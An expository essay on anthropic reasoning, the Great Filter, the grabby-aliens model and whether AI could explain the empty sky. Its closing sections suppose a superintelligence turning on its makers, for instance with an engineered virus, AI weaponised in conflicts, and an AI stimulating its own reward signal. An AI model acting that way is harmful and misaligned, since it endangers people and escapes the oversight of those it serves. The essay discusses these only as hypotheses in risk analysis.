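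The unit sampled could also be a community. Neal points out that the people who discuss the doomsday argument form an intellectual community, and that modern communications have joined many once-separate communities into one. If humanity colonised the Galaxy and stayed in touch, it might remain one community, while repeated collapses of civilisation would create many. Random sampling from communities would then favour colonisation.

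Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, on which reasonable people can differ. Neal answers that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, while a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement about who counts. That judgement changes the odds between worlds E and L from even to a thousand or a million to one.

Combining SIA with SSA avoids this problem. SIA multiplies by the size of the reference class and SSA divides by it, so the size cancels. We can therefore use any class that includes everyone who could have our evidence.

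### Conditioning on everything you know

Neal would replace both rules with full non-indexical conditioning. Under this method, you use everything you know, including all your memories, but only as evidence that somebody in the universe has them. You ignore the fact that this person is you.

If each civilisation at our stage has a tiny chance ε of producing someone with exactly your memories, the chance that such a person exists is ε in world E and about 1,000ε in world L. Full non-indexical conditioning therefore favours world L by a thousand to one, as SIA does, and it does so without a reference class. The method has trouble in an infinite universe, because someone with your memories would exist there on almost any theory. Neal recommends ignoring this problem, because such duplicates become likely only in a universe vastly larger than the part we can see.

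He also shows that the method doesn't favour crowding without limit. Your memories include no contact with aliens, and in a crowded galaxy somebody might have colonised the Earth before you were born. Neal writes the chance that someone with your memories exists as

p × e^(−fpV)

Here p measures how easily planets produce people like you, and therefore other civilisations. The factor f measures how likely each civilisation is to reach us or make itself known, and V measures how much of the past could have affected us in this way. The expected number of interfering civilisations is fpV. The formula peaks when this number is one, which gives a 37 per cent chance of silence. Neal concludes that the silence should not surprise us.

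The factor f includes the chance that civilisations avoid destroying themselves, so a low value is bad news. In Neal's example, applying the method lowers the average value of one component of f from 0.111 to 0.089 in the most crowded case. He considers this much less pessimistic than the doomsday argument. But the shift is small mainly because he assumed we already knew the component fairly well, with a 95 per cent range from 0.041 to 0.247. The shift can be far larger when we are much less certain.

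### What a search for distant civilisations could show

The physicist S. Jay Olson and the philosopher Toby Ord studied this less certain case. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates of human survival*, imagine civilisations like ours appearing at random through space at a rate γ. A fraction q of them go on to expand in all directions at a speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light. We must have appeared in space that nobody had yet occupied, so the number of observers in our position is proportional to

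γ × e^(−γqv³s)

where s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. The rate γ is extremely uncertain, and Olson and Ord treat every power of ten as equally likely across a vast range. Averaging over that range gives a result proportional to 1/(qv³). SIA therefore divides our prior probability for each value of q by q, and for each value of v by v³.

If we start out thinking it equally likely that half of civilisations like ours expand or that one in 2,000 does, applying SIA makes the pessimistic value a thousand times as likely as the other. If we start out thinking top speeds of 10 and 90 per cent of light speed equally likely, the slower one becomes 729 times as likely as the faster. Small values of q and v both leave more room for civilisations like ours to appear before others take the space. The calculation also accounts for Armstrong's point about time, since it includes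 only civilisations that appear at our moment in cosmic history.

A search for expanding civilisations would affect our estimates of v and q differently. If their expansion is slow, we should see many before they arrive, so finding none counts against low speeds. A perfect search that found nothing would return our estimate of v to where it was before we applied SIA. But it would leave the lower estimate of q unchanged, because doubling γ and halving q would produce the same sky. In this model, finding expanding civilisations would not change the estimate of q either. Only our own successful expansion would reverse it, and by then we would already have passed the danger.

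Olson and Ord argue that we can split q into separate chances, such as surviving until the technology exists and then choosing to expand. SIA lowers our estimate of each chance that applies to all civilisations at our stage, so we can't assume the comforting explanation that a low q means only that civilisations prefer to stay at home.

How far SIA lowers our estimated chance of survival depends on how uncertain we were. If we start by treating every survival chance between 50 and 100 per cent as equally likely, the average falls only from 75 to 72 per cent. But if we also give a probability of one in a million to a danger that only one civilisation in a billion survives, SIA makes that danger about 720 times as likely as all the other possibilities together. A danger we thought very unlikely can therefore dominate the result, as in the presumptuous philosopher problem.

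Olson and Ord suggest testing SIA's prediction that civilisations expand at low speeds. If spacecraft much faster than 20 per cent of light speed, the target of the Breakthrough Starshot project, proved practical, both SIA and the pessimism about survival that follows from it would lose support. However, the prediction is strong only if existing telescopes would have missed most expanding civilisations, and Olson and Ord leave open whether they would have. If telescopes would have detected most of them, SIA no longer predicts low speeds but still lowers q, so the test would be of little use.

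### How much depends on the rule

The choice of rule also affects how we interpret the evidence from Earth's history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared only planets where all the steps had succeeded, and gave no extra weight to hypotheses on which more planets succeed. That fits SSA limited to civilisations at our stage. SIA would favour a success rate of one planet in a hundred over a rate of one in 10^22 by a factor of 10^20. That factor would far outweigh the low probability, 0.03 per cent, that they gave to success rates above one in a hundred. A late filter would then have to be the main reason the sky is empty.

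Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's conclusion that the filter is probably behind us is vulnerable in the same way. It depends on very large early filters being plausible, and *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* points out that SIA makes them extremely unlikely.

The same work argues that SIA supports a different conclusion if civilisations can simulate minds like ours. Suppose the expanding civilisation in world E ran a million simulated histories of our stage, while nobody in world L ran any. World E would then contain about a thousand times as many observers with our evidence, so SIA would favour the early filter. But we would almost certainly be in a simulation, so we could infer little about our own prospects from the early filter.

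The results of more detailed models still depend on which rule is used. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, SIA gives high confidence that the universe will contain many expanding civilisations, while SSA gives more weight to our being alone. Grace's conclusion that we should worry more anyway holds only if one of the rules she considered is right. *Antropocentric Bias* denies that any of them is, arguing that this kind of anthropic reasoning is incoherent and unlike ordinary statistical corrections for selection effects.

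Someone who gives equal credence to SIA and to SSA limited to civilisations at our stage could average the two results. The probability of world L would then be about 75 per cent. Our chance of expanding would be about 25 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under SSA and 0.2 per cent under SIA. These three estimates of our chance rest on the same facts about the sky and the same prior probabilities, so we cannot settle which one to use with better telescopes alone.

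## What changes if civilisations expand almost as fast as light

We can see an expanding civilisation coming only if its light reaches us well before it does. One that spread almost as fast as light would arrive soon after its light, and nobody like us would evolve in places it had already reached. Nearly every young civilisation might therefore see an empty sky, even if expansion were common.

### A front close behind its light

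If a civilisation d light-years away begins to expand at a fraction β of the speed of light, we could see the first signs after d years and its ships would arrive after d/β years, giving us d/β − d years of warning. At 0.999 of light speed, ships crossing the width of the Galaxy, 100,000 light-years, would arrive about 100 years after the first signs.

Speed also affects how many expansions we could see at all. Light from an expansion that began t years ago has reached us if it began within t light-years, but the ships have reached us only if it began within βt light-years. The ships' sphere has β³ times the volume of the light's sphere. Of all the expansions that began in our past light cone, a share of 1 − β³ would therefore be visible but still on their way:

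| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Warning over 100,000 light-years | Warning over a billion light-years | Share visible but not yet here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900,000 years | 9 billion years | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 100,000 years | 1 billion years | 87.5% |
| 0.9 | 11,000 years | 110 million years | 27% |
| 0.99 | 1,000 years | 10 million years | 3% |
| 0.999 | 100 years | 1 million years | 0.3% |

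The warning times ignore the stretching of space.

If we take it as given that the Earth is free of colonists, an empty sky is hardly evidence against very fast expansion. Suppose we should expect ten expansions in our past light cone. The chance that there are none is about 1 in 22,000, so an empty sky would be strong evidence against this assumption if we could have evolved anywhere. But we could not have evolved in a place that colonists had already taken. Among the places still free, 97 per cent would have an empty sky if the colonists moved at 0.999 of light speed, compared with only 1 in 6,300 at half light speed.

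A commenter made this objection in the discussion of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong about unfriendly artificial intelligence. The commenter expected humanity to reach a singularity less than 200 years after becoming detectable from other stars. If other civilisations were similar, two would seldom be at this stage at the same time, and each would have little time to see an expansion front approaching at almost the speed of light. New civilisations would therefore see no sign of others even if every civilisation expanded successfully.

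### The missing latecomers

Another commenter replied that colonisation would have prevented our observations just as surely as a visible wave of colonists would. If fast expansion were common, colonists would have taken most places long ago, so the great majority of civilisations with empty skies would have arisen much earlier in cosmic history than ours. On this view, it makes no difference whether we count the observers who see what we see, as SIA requires, or calculate their share of all observers, as SSA does.

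To see how strong this reply is, suppose that civilisations arise at a constant rate and expand at nearly the speed of light, and that the expected number of expansions in our past light cone is again ten. Colonists would have taken half of all places by the time the universe was about half its present age. Of all the civilisations that ever saw an empty sky, only about two in a million would arise as late as we did. If the expected number were one, about 7 per cent would, so our arriving this late would not be very surprising.

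So the reply restores Hanson's limit. However fast colonists travel, the expected number of expansions that could have reached us by now can't be much more than one. The commenter who raised the objection admitted that our late arrival was worrying.

Others in the discussion doubted that anything could travel so fast between the stars. At 0.999 of light speed, a microgram of dust would hit a probe with the energy of about half a tonne of TNT. Particle accelerators already push single particles even closer to light speed, but a probe must also stop at its destination, and nobody in the discussion had worked out how. One commenter suggested abandoning matter and expanding as patterns of light, but beams of light barely affect one another, so they would make very poor computers. The 100-year lag applies only within our own Galaxy. Civilisations from distant galaxies would have to travel even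 closer to light speed to give so little warning.

### Are we late or early?

The reply assumes that we arrived late compared with other civilisations that see an empty sky. Hanson and colleagues argue that if nobody ever filled the universe, we would have arrived surprisingly early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last about 2,000 times as long. Only about 8 per cent of the gas between the stars has turned into stars so far. If planets around all these stars can support life, most of the time available for life is still to come.

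Hard steps make the puzzle much worse. The chance of completing n hard steps within W years is proportional to W^n. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as the Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Hanson and colleagues combined this rule with estimates of when stars form and how long their planets last. They found that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years, six hard steps would place us in roughly the first tenth of all civilisations.

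One proposed explanation for why we arrived so early is that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, after which no new civilisation can arise in empty space. Our date would then be typical of civilisations that ever arise there, because the expansion prevents the later ones that would have made us look unusual. It doesn't cause us to arrive early. Like the doomsday argument, this reasoning treats our date as a random draw from a group that includes civilisations not yet born. If we reject that assumption, our early date doesn't need explaining.

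### Three numbers from three observations

Hanson and colleagues call civilisations "grabby" if they expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and disappear only when other grabby civilisations replace them. Their model has three parameters, and they estimate each from something we can observe.

- **How sharply the chance of a new expanding civilisation rises with time.** This is the power n in the rule for hard steps. The time the Earth has left again suggests about four hard steps, while the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear suggest about twelve. They use six as a cautious middle value and treat anything from three to twelve as plausible. For large regions of space the power tends to be higher than for a single planet, while easy but slow steps would lower it.
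- **How often expanding civilisations arise.** They assume that today's date is a random draw from the dates on which expanding civilisations begin. Humanity need not actually expand for this to work. In the same way, you could estimate a planet's gravity from how high you could jump there, without jumping.
- **How fast they expand.** This comes from the empty sky. At the typical date when an expanding civilisation begins, others already occupy a third to a half of the universe in the model. If they moved slowly, we would probably see their territories, and most would look much larger than the full moon.

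The simulation scatters 100 million possible starting points through a box of space and time, with more of them at later dates. It then goes through the points in order of time and deletes any that an earlier civilisation would already have overrun. The remaining points show where and when expanding civilisations begin. Changing the civilisations' speed or the unit of time only stretches the pattern, so one set of simulations covers every combination of the two.

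The empty sky is strong evidence against expansion speeds below about a third of light speed, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that expanding civilisations travel at more than half of it. The selection effect that makes an empty sky weak evidence against fast colonists also makes it evidence that any colonists are fast. This inference holds only if colonised territory looks different enough for us to notice. If the changes are subtle, colonists could be slower, and astronomers might find their borders as long circular arcs across the sky.

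### When we would meet the others

Hanson and colleagues estimate that expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that our descendants, if they expand, could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Two of their scenarios show how the results depend on the inputs:

| | Power of 6, half of light speed | Power of 12, three quarters of light speed |
|---|---|---|
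| Middle half of starting dates, in years after the Big Bang | 15.3 to 21.2 billion | 13.5 to 16.0 billion |
| Middle half of times until a meeting | 490 million to 2.2 billion years | 190 to 880 million years |
| Time within which a meeting has a 1 per cent chance | 19 million years | 6 million years |

With a higher power, civilisations start closer together in time, so each has less time to spread before it meets its neighbours. If a civilisation waited long enough, rivals would therefore limit how much space it could still reach.

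Each civilisation would eventually control between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Most galaxies are small. The Milky Way has about as many stars as a thousand average galaxies, so in number of stars this range is equivalent to 100 to 30,000 galaxies like ours.

The astrophysicist Avi Loeb objects that travel near light speed would need unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding, and David Kipping that no experiment could disprove the assumption of such speeds. Hanson answers both in a blog post, *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*. He says that the speed is inferred from the data, not assumed, and that engineering studies and our own spacecraft will show how fast anyone can travel long before we meet aliens. He adds that promising designs already exist for travel at 0.15 of light speed.

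His answer to Kipping is sound, but his answer to Loeb is incomplete. The data support high speeds only if we assume that many visible expanding civilisations exist. If engineers found that nothing could travel between galaxies at a third of light speed, we should conclude that such civilisations are rare or hard to see, because the model could no longer explain the empty sky.

### Cook's replication

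Tristan Cook rebuilt the model in 2022 at the Center on Long-Term Risk. He replaced its three fitted numbers with eight parameters and gave each a range of possible values. These included the number and difficulty of the hard steps, the longest time a planet can stay habitable, the speed of expansion, and the share of civilisations that expand. He then weighted each combination of values by how well it accounted for our having arisen 4.5 billion years into Earth's habitable life and seeing no expanding civilisations.

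He did this under both SIA and SSA, and with three priors that differ in how common they make intelligent life. These are the resulting probabilities that we are alone in the observable universe:

| Rule | Life common | Middle prior | Life rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| SSA, only civilisations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, including expanded civilisations | 68% | 89% | 95% |

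SIA thus supports the conclusion of Hanson and colleagues that there are many expanding civilisations, but for a different reason. It gives more weight to universes where many civilisations like ours arise. Our earliness is not a puzzle under SIA, because later civilisations don't change the number of observers in our situation. Cook says that Hanson's team implicitly used SSA with civilisations that have not expanded as the reference class, but he finds that under this rule we are probably alone.

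Our date would also be typical if planets stay habitable for only about as long as the Earth. The long-lived planets that made us look early would then drop out of the comparison, and no deadline would be needed to explain our date. Under SSA, Cook's calculation strongly favours this explanation.

He also accuses Hanson's team of changing the reference class halfway. They compare us with civilisations on planets that last about as long as ours when they estimate the number of hard steps from the time the Earth has left, but with civilisations on all planets when they argue that we are early. If we use only planets like the Earth throughout, we aren't especially early, because new stars are becoming rarer and nearly all such civilisations will appear within about the next 50 billion years. If we use all planets throughout and some last very long, our presence on a short-lived one is evidence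 that there are few hard steps, perhaps only one.

Hanson replied in *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, a blog post of July 2022. He says Cook only repeats the original point that without a deadline we must assume either few hard steps or short-lived planets. He also objects to Cook's priors, whose median for the longest habitable lifetime is about 10 billion years, while Hanson puts the median lifetime of actual planets at about 5,000 billion. When Cook tried a prior with a median of 500 billion years, 60 per cent of the resulting probability still went to cases with less than one expanding civilisation per observable universe. That is too few to create a deadline, so Hanson thinks the result cannot show that a deadline fails to explain why we appeared so early.

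Hanson is right that the priors matter, but a deadline solves less of the puzzle than he suggests. In Cook's example, the universe became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and colonists fill it by 20 billion. A long-lived planet could then have 15 billion years for its hard steps, about three times as long as the Earth has. With six hard steps, it would be about 730 (3^6) times as likely as the Earth to produce a civilisation. We would still be unusual for living on a short-lived planet, unless most planets became habitable only at about the same time as ours.

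### What the dim stars could tell us

Much of the case for a deadline therefore depends on the small, dim stars that outlive the Sun. Kipping and Loeb both think planets around the dimmest of these, red dwarfs, may be unable to support advanced life. Such planets orbit so close to their star that one side may always face it, and flares may strip away their atmospheres. If Kipping is right that creatures like us can't develop there, we lose the main reason to think we are early.

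Hanson and colleagues reply that, in their calculations, we still look early unless hardly any civilisations arise around dim stars. They also think these problems may rule out only life that develops as ours did. Many planets seem to be covered by oceans, which would protect their inhabitants from most of the dangers. However, nobody knows whether a technological civilisation can arise in an ocean, so this possibility gives their argument little support.

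Further study of red dwarf planets could change the result under SSA. Cook finds that someone who uses SSA and is certain that planets of long-lived stars such as these can support advanced life should expect other expanding civilisations. Under SIA, the answer hardly depends on whether these planets can support advanced life.

### The chance that a civilisation like ours expands

Hanson's original argument gave only an upper limit on Np, where N is the number of civilisations at our stage and p is the chance that each expands. The loud-aliens model puts Np close to that limit. If colonists have taken 40 to 50 per cent of space, the expected number of expansions that would have reached a typical place by now is between about 0.5 and 0.7. So p would be very roughly 1/N, rather than far below it.

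The model doesn't tell us N, and so it doesn't tell us p. Hanson and colleagues instead calculate how many quiet civilisations there must be for each expanding one before we should expect to find even one other quiet civilisation:

| Where we expect one other quiet civilisation | Quiet civilisations per expanding one | Chance that a quiet one expands |
|---|---|---|
| Active somewhere on our past light cone | more than 1,000 | below 1 in 1,000 |
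| Ever in our Galaxy | more than 10,000 | below 1 in 10,000 |
| Active in our Galaxy now | more than 10 million | below 1 in 10 million |

These figures assume a power of six and expansion at nearly the speed of light. At half that speed, the required numbers are four to eight times smaller. The figures for active civilisations also assume that each lasts a million years. If each lasts only 100,000 years, the required numbers are ten times larger.

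Loeb took the figure of 10,000 to mean that our own chance of expanding is below 1 in 10,000. Hanson points out in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* that this follows only if we assume that another civilisation has existed in our Galaxy. If we assume that none has, there are probably fewer than 10,000 quiet civilisations for each expanding one, and our chance could be high. When a member of Hanson's team asked people on Twitter about humanity's prospects, the median answer corresponded to 2.5 quiet civilisations per expanding one, or a 40 per cent chance of expanding. If that ratio held for civilisations in general, almost certainly no other civilisation would ever have existed in our Galaxy.

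Kipping, by contrast, thinks that intelligence may be almost inevitable on a planet like ours, given a few billion years, but that the chance of going on to expand may be incredibly small. Hanson considers this very bad news about our future.

SIA makes low chances of expansion more probable, as Grace found, and as Olson and Ord did. In the simulated universe that best fits our situation in Cook's study, about 2.5 per cent of civilisations like ours expand. Around 7,000 expand in a volume the size of the observable universe, and they already control 22 per cent of it. But Cook's priors exclude any share below one per cent, so he could not have found a chance as low as 1 in 10,000, however strongly SIA favoured it.

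## Which catastrophes could be the filter, and whether AI could be

If very few civilisations like ours expand, something must stop the rest. Most of the dangers that worry us could not stop so many. Bostrom warns that a danger can be quite likely to destroy humanity and still be a poor explanation for why we see no other civilisations, because a few survivors elsewhere would be enough to fill the Galaxy.

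A catastrophe can be a late filter only if it

- strikes almost every civilisation at our stage,
- is permanent, and
- leaves nothing behind that could expand, including machines.

To be the filter on its own, a catastrophe would have to destroy almost every civilisation that reached our stage. If a million civilisations reached it early enough for us to see the results, a danger that killed nine in ten would still leave 100,000 to expand. Several dangers could combine, but if each killed half of the civilisations that faced it, it would take about 20 of them to reduce a million to one.

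| Catastrophe | Strikes almost every civilisation? | Permanent? | Leaves nothing that expands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or supervolcano | No | Only if it kills everyone | Yes |
| Nuclear war | Doubtful | Only if it kills everyone | Yes |
| Engineered disease | Possibly, if it becomes easy to make | Only if it kills everyone | Yes, unless machines carry on |
| Lasting totalitarian rule | Doubtful | Possibly | Only if the rulers forbid expansion |
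| Unknown technology | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| AI that outlives its makers | Possibly | Yes | Probably not |

### Natural disasters

Asteroids and supervolcanoes strike at random, so some civilisations would escape them. *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023) cites an estimate that all natural causes together have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance per year of wiping out humanity. At that rate, about half of all civilisations would survive for 10,000 years.

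Bailey notes that the geological record may understate such dangers, because nobody is around to study planets where a disaster killed everyone. But the true risk would have to be about 200 times that limit for natural disasters to eliminate all but one civilisation in a million within a thousand years.

*Fermi and Lotka* (2018) proposes that the filter is simply the accumulated odds of survival in a dangerous universe, and names gamma-ray bursts as perhaps the closest thing we know to a single natural filter. This explanation works better for the past than for the future. Small risks had billions of years to add up before humans evolved, but a civilisation at our stage may need only a few centuries or millennia to start expanding.

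### Wars and diseases

Other civilisations rose after Rome and the Maya cities fell. Bostrom argues that such collapses can't explain why we see no sign of alien civilisations, because a species on a planet much older than ours could have gone through a thousand of them and still have reached Earth hundreds of millions of years ago.

Hanson extends this reasoning to extinction in *Two Types of Future Filters*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He expects the Earth to support life for another 1.5 billion years and doubts that life has taken any hard step in the past half billion years. Even if a disaster killed nearly all multicellular life, complex cells and sex would probably survive, and evolution could produce something like humans again. He concludes that such a disaster would delay expansion without adding to the filter.

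This conclusion is too strong for disasters that civilisations bring on themselves, because the next civilisation would face the same danger. Recovery lets a planet try again, so its chances depend on how many attempts it has time for. Suppose a technology destroys 99.99 per cent of the civilisations that discover it. If survivors rebuild within 10,000 years, a billion years allows 100,000 attempts, and at least one will almost certainly succeed. If everyone dies and intelligence takes 100 million years to evolve again, the same period allows only about ten attempts, and 99.9 per cent of planets still fail. If intelligence is itself a hard step, there may be no second attempt.

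A war could therefore be a filter if it killed everyone, but probably not if a few million people survived. Bostrom's list of dangers includes nuclear war only if it is fought with much larger stockpiles than today's. Bailey considers nuclear war an unlikely filter because few countries can build the weapons and humanity has already survived the Cold War. The first reason is good, but the second is weaker, because any civilisation that was going to destroy itself next century would also have survived until now.

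An engineered disease could be a stronger candidate, because creating one might eventually take far fewer people and resources than building a nuclear arsenal. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum about suffering and the Fermi paradox argues that part of a population might cause extinction deliberately, which would make attempts more frequent and more likely to succeed. In Bostrom's image of a single match, one faction is enough to start an expansion. But if anyone can make a germ that kills the whole species, a single faction could also prevent that expansion.

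Even so, to be the filter, the disease would have to kill every isolated group in nearly every civilisation. Some would presumably find a defence in time, or settle other worlds before the means of attack became cheap.

### Governments that forbid expansion

Bostrom's list also includes a permanent global dictatorship that uses surveillance and mind control to prevent revolution. Such a government could stop expansion without harming anyone. Hanson suggests that a world government might forbid interstellar colonies for fear that they would escape its control and become more powerful than it. He calls this a disaster of "too much coordination", as opposed to wars and other disasters that a world government might have prevented. He doubts that either kind is likely, but worries about both about equally.

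To be a filter, the ban on expansion would have to last as long as the civilisation did. A government that fell after ten million years would only have delayed expansion. Nearly every civilisation would also need such a government, and some rulers would surely choose to expand instead. An expanding dictatorship would be a catastrophe for its subjects, but it would be as visible from Earth as any other expanding civilisation.

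### A discovery that nobody survives

Bostrom considers a technology we have not yet discovered the most plausible late filter. Almost every advanced civilisation would have to discover it, and the discovery would almost always have to lead to an existential catastrophe. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, which could explain why so many independent civilisations were destroyed in the same way. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* gave the example of a physics experiment that every civilisation eventually tries and that unexpectedly wrecks its planet.

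To be the filter, a catastrophe would have to do fairly local damage. In *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*, Grace rules out any disaster that destroys space, because we would not be here if one had happened to another civilization within reach of us.

The discovery would also have to come before interstellar probes. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* notes that any filter which strikes after a civilisation develops them is irrelevant to the Fermi paradox, since the probes would keep spreading. Civilisations presumably discover things in different orders, so some should build probes before they make the fatal discovery. A deadly technology avoids this problem only if probes can't be built without it.

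Bostrom's candidate passes all three tests largely because it is unspecified. We have no evidence that a technology with these properties exists, and every known candidate either fails at least one test or depends on strong assumptions. That makes a large late filter less plausible but doesn't rule one out, because a civilisation about to make a fatal discovery wouldn't know of it either.

### Why an expanding AI would be visible

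AI seems a natural candidate for this deadly technology because almost every advanced civilisation might build it, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals could wipe out its makers. But a machine able to defeat an entire civilisation could probably also build spacecraft. If it then spread from star to star, it would itself be the kind of expanding civilisation that the filter is supposed to prevent.

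*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* takes this argument from Hanson's parenthetical remark that the disaster ahead "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible." Grace had made the same point in 2010, the year she argued in *SIA doomsday* that much of the filter is probably ahead of us. For her, human extinction is a filter only if it also prevents space colonisation, and a superintelligent AI would presumably colonise the stars better than humans could.

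Suppose 100 older civilisations reached our stage close enough and early enough for us to see the results, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of producing an expanding AI. The chance of seeing none is 0.9^100, or about 0.003 per cent. So either there were far fewer civilisations, or each had a much smaller chance of producing such an AI. If AIs that expand at nearly the speed of light were common, one would probably have taken the Earth before we evolved, even though such an AI would be hard to see coming.

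This doesn't yet tell us how likely we are to build one. Suppose we initially give even odds to an early filter, with no other civilisations at our stage, and to a late filter, with 100 of them. We also give even odds to a 10 per cent and a 0.01 per cent chance that a civilisation like ours produces an expanding AI. The empty sky then changes the probabilities as follows:

| Filter | Chance of producing an expanding AI | Probability before | Chance of an empty sky | Probability after |
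|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 25% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Early | 0.01% | 25% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Late | 10% | 25% | 0.003% | 0.001% |
| Late | 0.01% | 25% | 99% | 33.1% |

We start with an average estimate of about 5 per cent for our own chance of producing an expanding AI. If we learned that the filter was late, we should lower that estimate to about 0.01 per cent. We should leave it at about 5 per cent if the filter turned out to be early, because no other civilisation would have developed AI. So the more confident we are that the filter is late, the less we should fear an expanding AI.

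*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* concludes that the silence should substantially reduce the share of existential risk we attribute to AI. The size of the reduction depends on how likely we think a late filter is. The post also gives a case in which there is no reduction. If a planet had a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life had a one in ten chance of getting safely through an intelligence explosion, the sky would be empty and AI would still be extremely dangerous.

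*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* shows how easy it is to overlook this case. It assumes that we are not unique and infers that some limit will stop us before an AI could consume resources without bound. It therefore dismisses the usual fear of AI but treats the Great Filter as a major concern. The inference fails if we are the only civilisation in our past light cone to have come this far.

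A commenter on the 2012 post observed that a late filter not caused by AI would imply some unidentified danger much more likely than an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. AI's share of the risk would fall mainly because the total had risen, so a smaller share is not good news in itself. The chance of a successful singularity would also fall, since a superintelligence that served its makers well and expanded would be just as visible as an uncontrolled one.

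Another commenter replied that people at the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, had always believed that unfriendly AI makes the puzzle of the filter worse. Their fear of AI did not come from the silence, so rejecting AI as an explanation for it gave them no reason to fear AI less.

Grace adds that how we should rank the dangers depends on the rule for counting observers. SIA makes a late filter more probable, so under it we should give more priority to dangers that could be filters and less to AI. Under SSA with a broad reference class, the ordinary doomsday argument can raise the probability of any catastrophe that cuts the future short, even one that leaves an expanding AI behind.

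### Armstrong's dilemma

Armstrong argued in *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* (2014) that a civilisation with AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must strike before a civilisation develops AI. If AI is easy to develop, we might already have built it or be about to. The filter must therefore be behind us unless AI is hard.

The argument's weak point is that it is imprecise about timing. One commenter objected that civilisations might tend to die just before they develop AI, in which case we could be extinct within 50 years. Another found this unlikely, because civilisations would develop technologies in different orders, and the deadly one would have to come just before superintelligence in nearly all of them. The second commenter suggested that AI-powered weapons might meet this condition. This is a good suggestion, because partly capable AI must come before fully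 capable AI whatever else a civilisation has invented.

Other readers questioned whether colonisation is easy even for an AI. One said that if there is a Great Filter, something surprising must be happening somewhere, so we can't dismiss a possibility just because it seems unlikely. If interstellar travel is infeasible even for machines, a late filter could come after AI, and an AI that killed its makers would leave no trace we could see from Earth.

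### Garrett's two hundred years

In *Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett argues that AI is the filter. He thinks AI advances much faster than space travel, so civilisations will face its dangers while still living on a single planet. Even before AI becomes superintelligent, rival groups will probably weaponise it, and its rapid decisions could escalate a conflict into nuclear war. A later superintelligence might see its makers as a nuisance and kill them, for instance with an engineered virus.

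Garrett infers that a civilisation can communicate by radio for only about 100 to 200 years. In the Drake equation, he puts the product of the three astronomical factors at 0.1 per year and, optimistically, the product of the next three also at 0.1. Multiplying these by the communicating lifetime, L, gives 0.01 × L communicating civilisations in the Galaxy. If L is 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist at a time, so we should not be surprised that radio searches have found none.

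But the same figures imply that a new civilisation appears every hundred years, or about 50 million in our Galaxy over the past five billion years. Short lives explain why few of them are transmitting now, but AI could explain why none has settled the Galaxy only if it stopped practically all 50 million, along with any machines they left behind. If one in a million produced an AI that survived and expanded, there would have been about 50 expansions.

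Garrett says that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the Galaxy. He takes the absence of civilisations that span many stars as further evidence that something stops them within a few centuries. This fits his scenario of a war that destroys both the makers and their machines, but not the scenario in which a superintelligence kills its makers and survives. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) makes this objection, noting that the window of 100 to 200 years may apply to biological civilisations, but the machines that replace them should also become visible.

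Garrett's remedy has a similar problem. He recommends settling several planets so that if AI destroys one, the others can survive and learn from it. A reader of Centauri Dreams replied that a hostile superintelligence would reach the colonies before the colonists, since machines tolerate much higher accelerations. Separate settlements would offer better protection against a war on Earth than against an AI that pursued its makers.

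Garrett's later paper offers a different explanation of the silence. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, suggests that civilisations may last a very long time but soon use technology we can't recognise. In his model, a civilisation's technology improves exponentially at a rate α, and we can detect it only between a lower level K_min and an upper level K_max. The time for which we can detect it is

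τ = ln(K_max/K_min) ÷ α

If technology improves a millionfold between the two levels, the logarithm is about 14. A civilisation whose technology doubles every 25 years remains detectable for about 500 years, and one whose technology doubles every five years remains so for about 100. If a superintelligence were improving itself, this period might shrink to 20 years or less.

The model gives a good reason why radio searches might fail, but Hanson's argument doesn't rely on those searches. Garrett himself recommends searching for waste heat and other large, persistent signs of technology. The long-lived civilisations in his model would explain the silence only if they also left our solar system alone.

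### Machines that stay at home

AI could still be the filter if it destroyed its makers and then failed to expand. Several writers have proposed ways this might happen:

- **The machines stop working.** Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes falling populations as the filter. Machines replace the missing workers, but they remain tools and stop once their makers are extinct.
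- **The AI destroys itself.** It might wish to end its own existence, or destroy itself by mistake.
- **The AI wants very little.** It might stimulate its own reward signal indefinitely, or care only about events on its home planet.

Dougan goes further and infers that machines will never become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonising the universe. This doesn't follow, because a probe needs to navigate, mine and copy itself, and Dougan doesn't show that it must be conscious to do so. We may also see no probes because no other civilisations ever existed to build them. Falling populations are a doubtful filter in any case, because groups that kept having many children would make up a growing share of the population.

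A self-destructive AI is possible, but a civilisation could launch simple self-replicating probes before building one. To be the filter, such AIs would also have to destroy themselves in nearly every case, including those where their makers had designed them differently.

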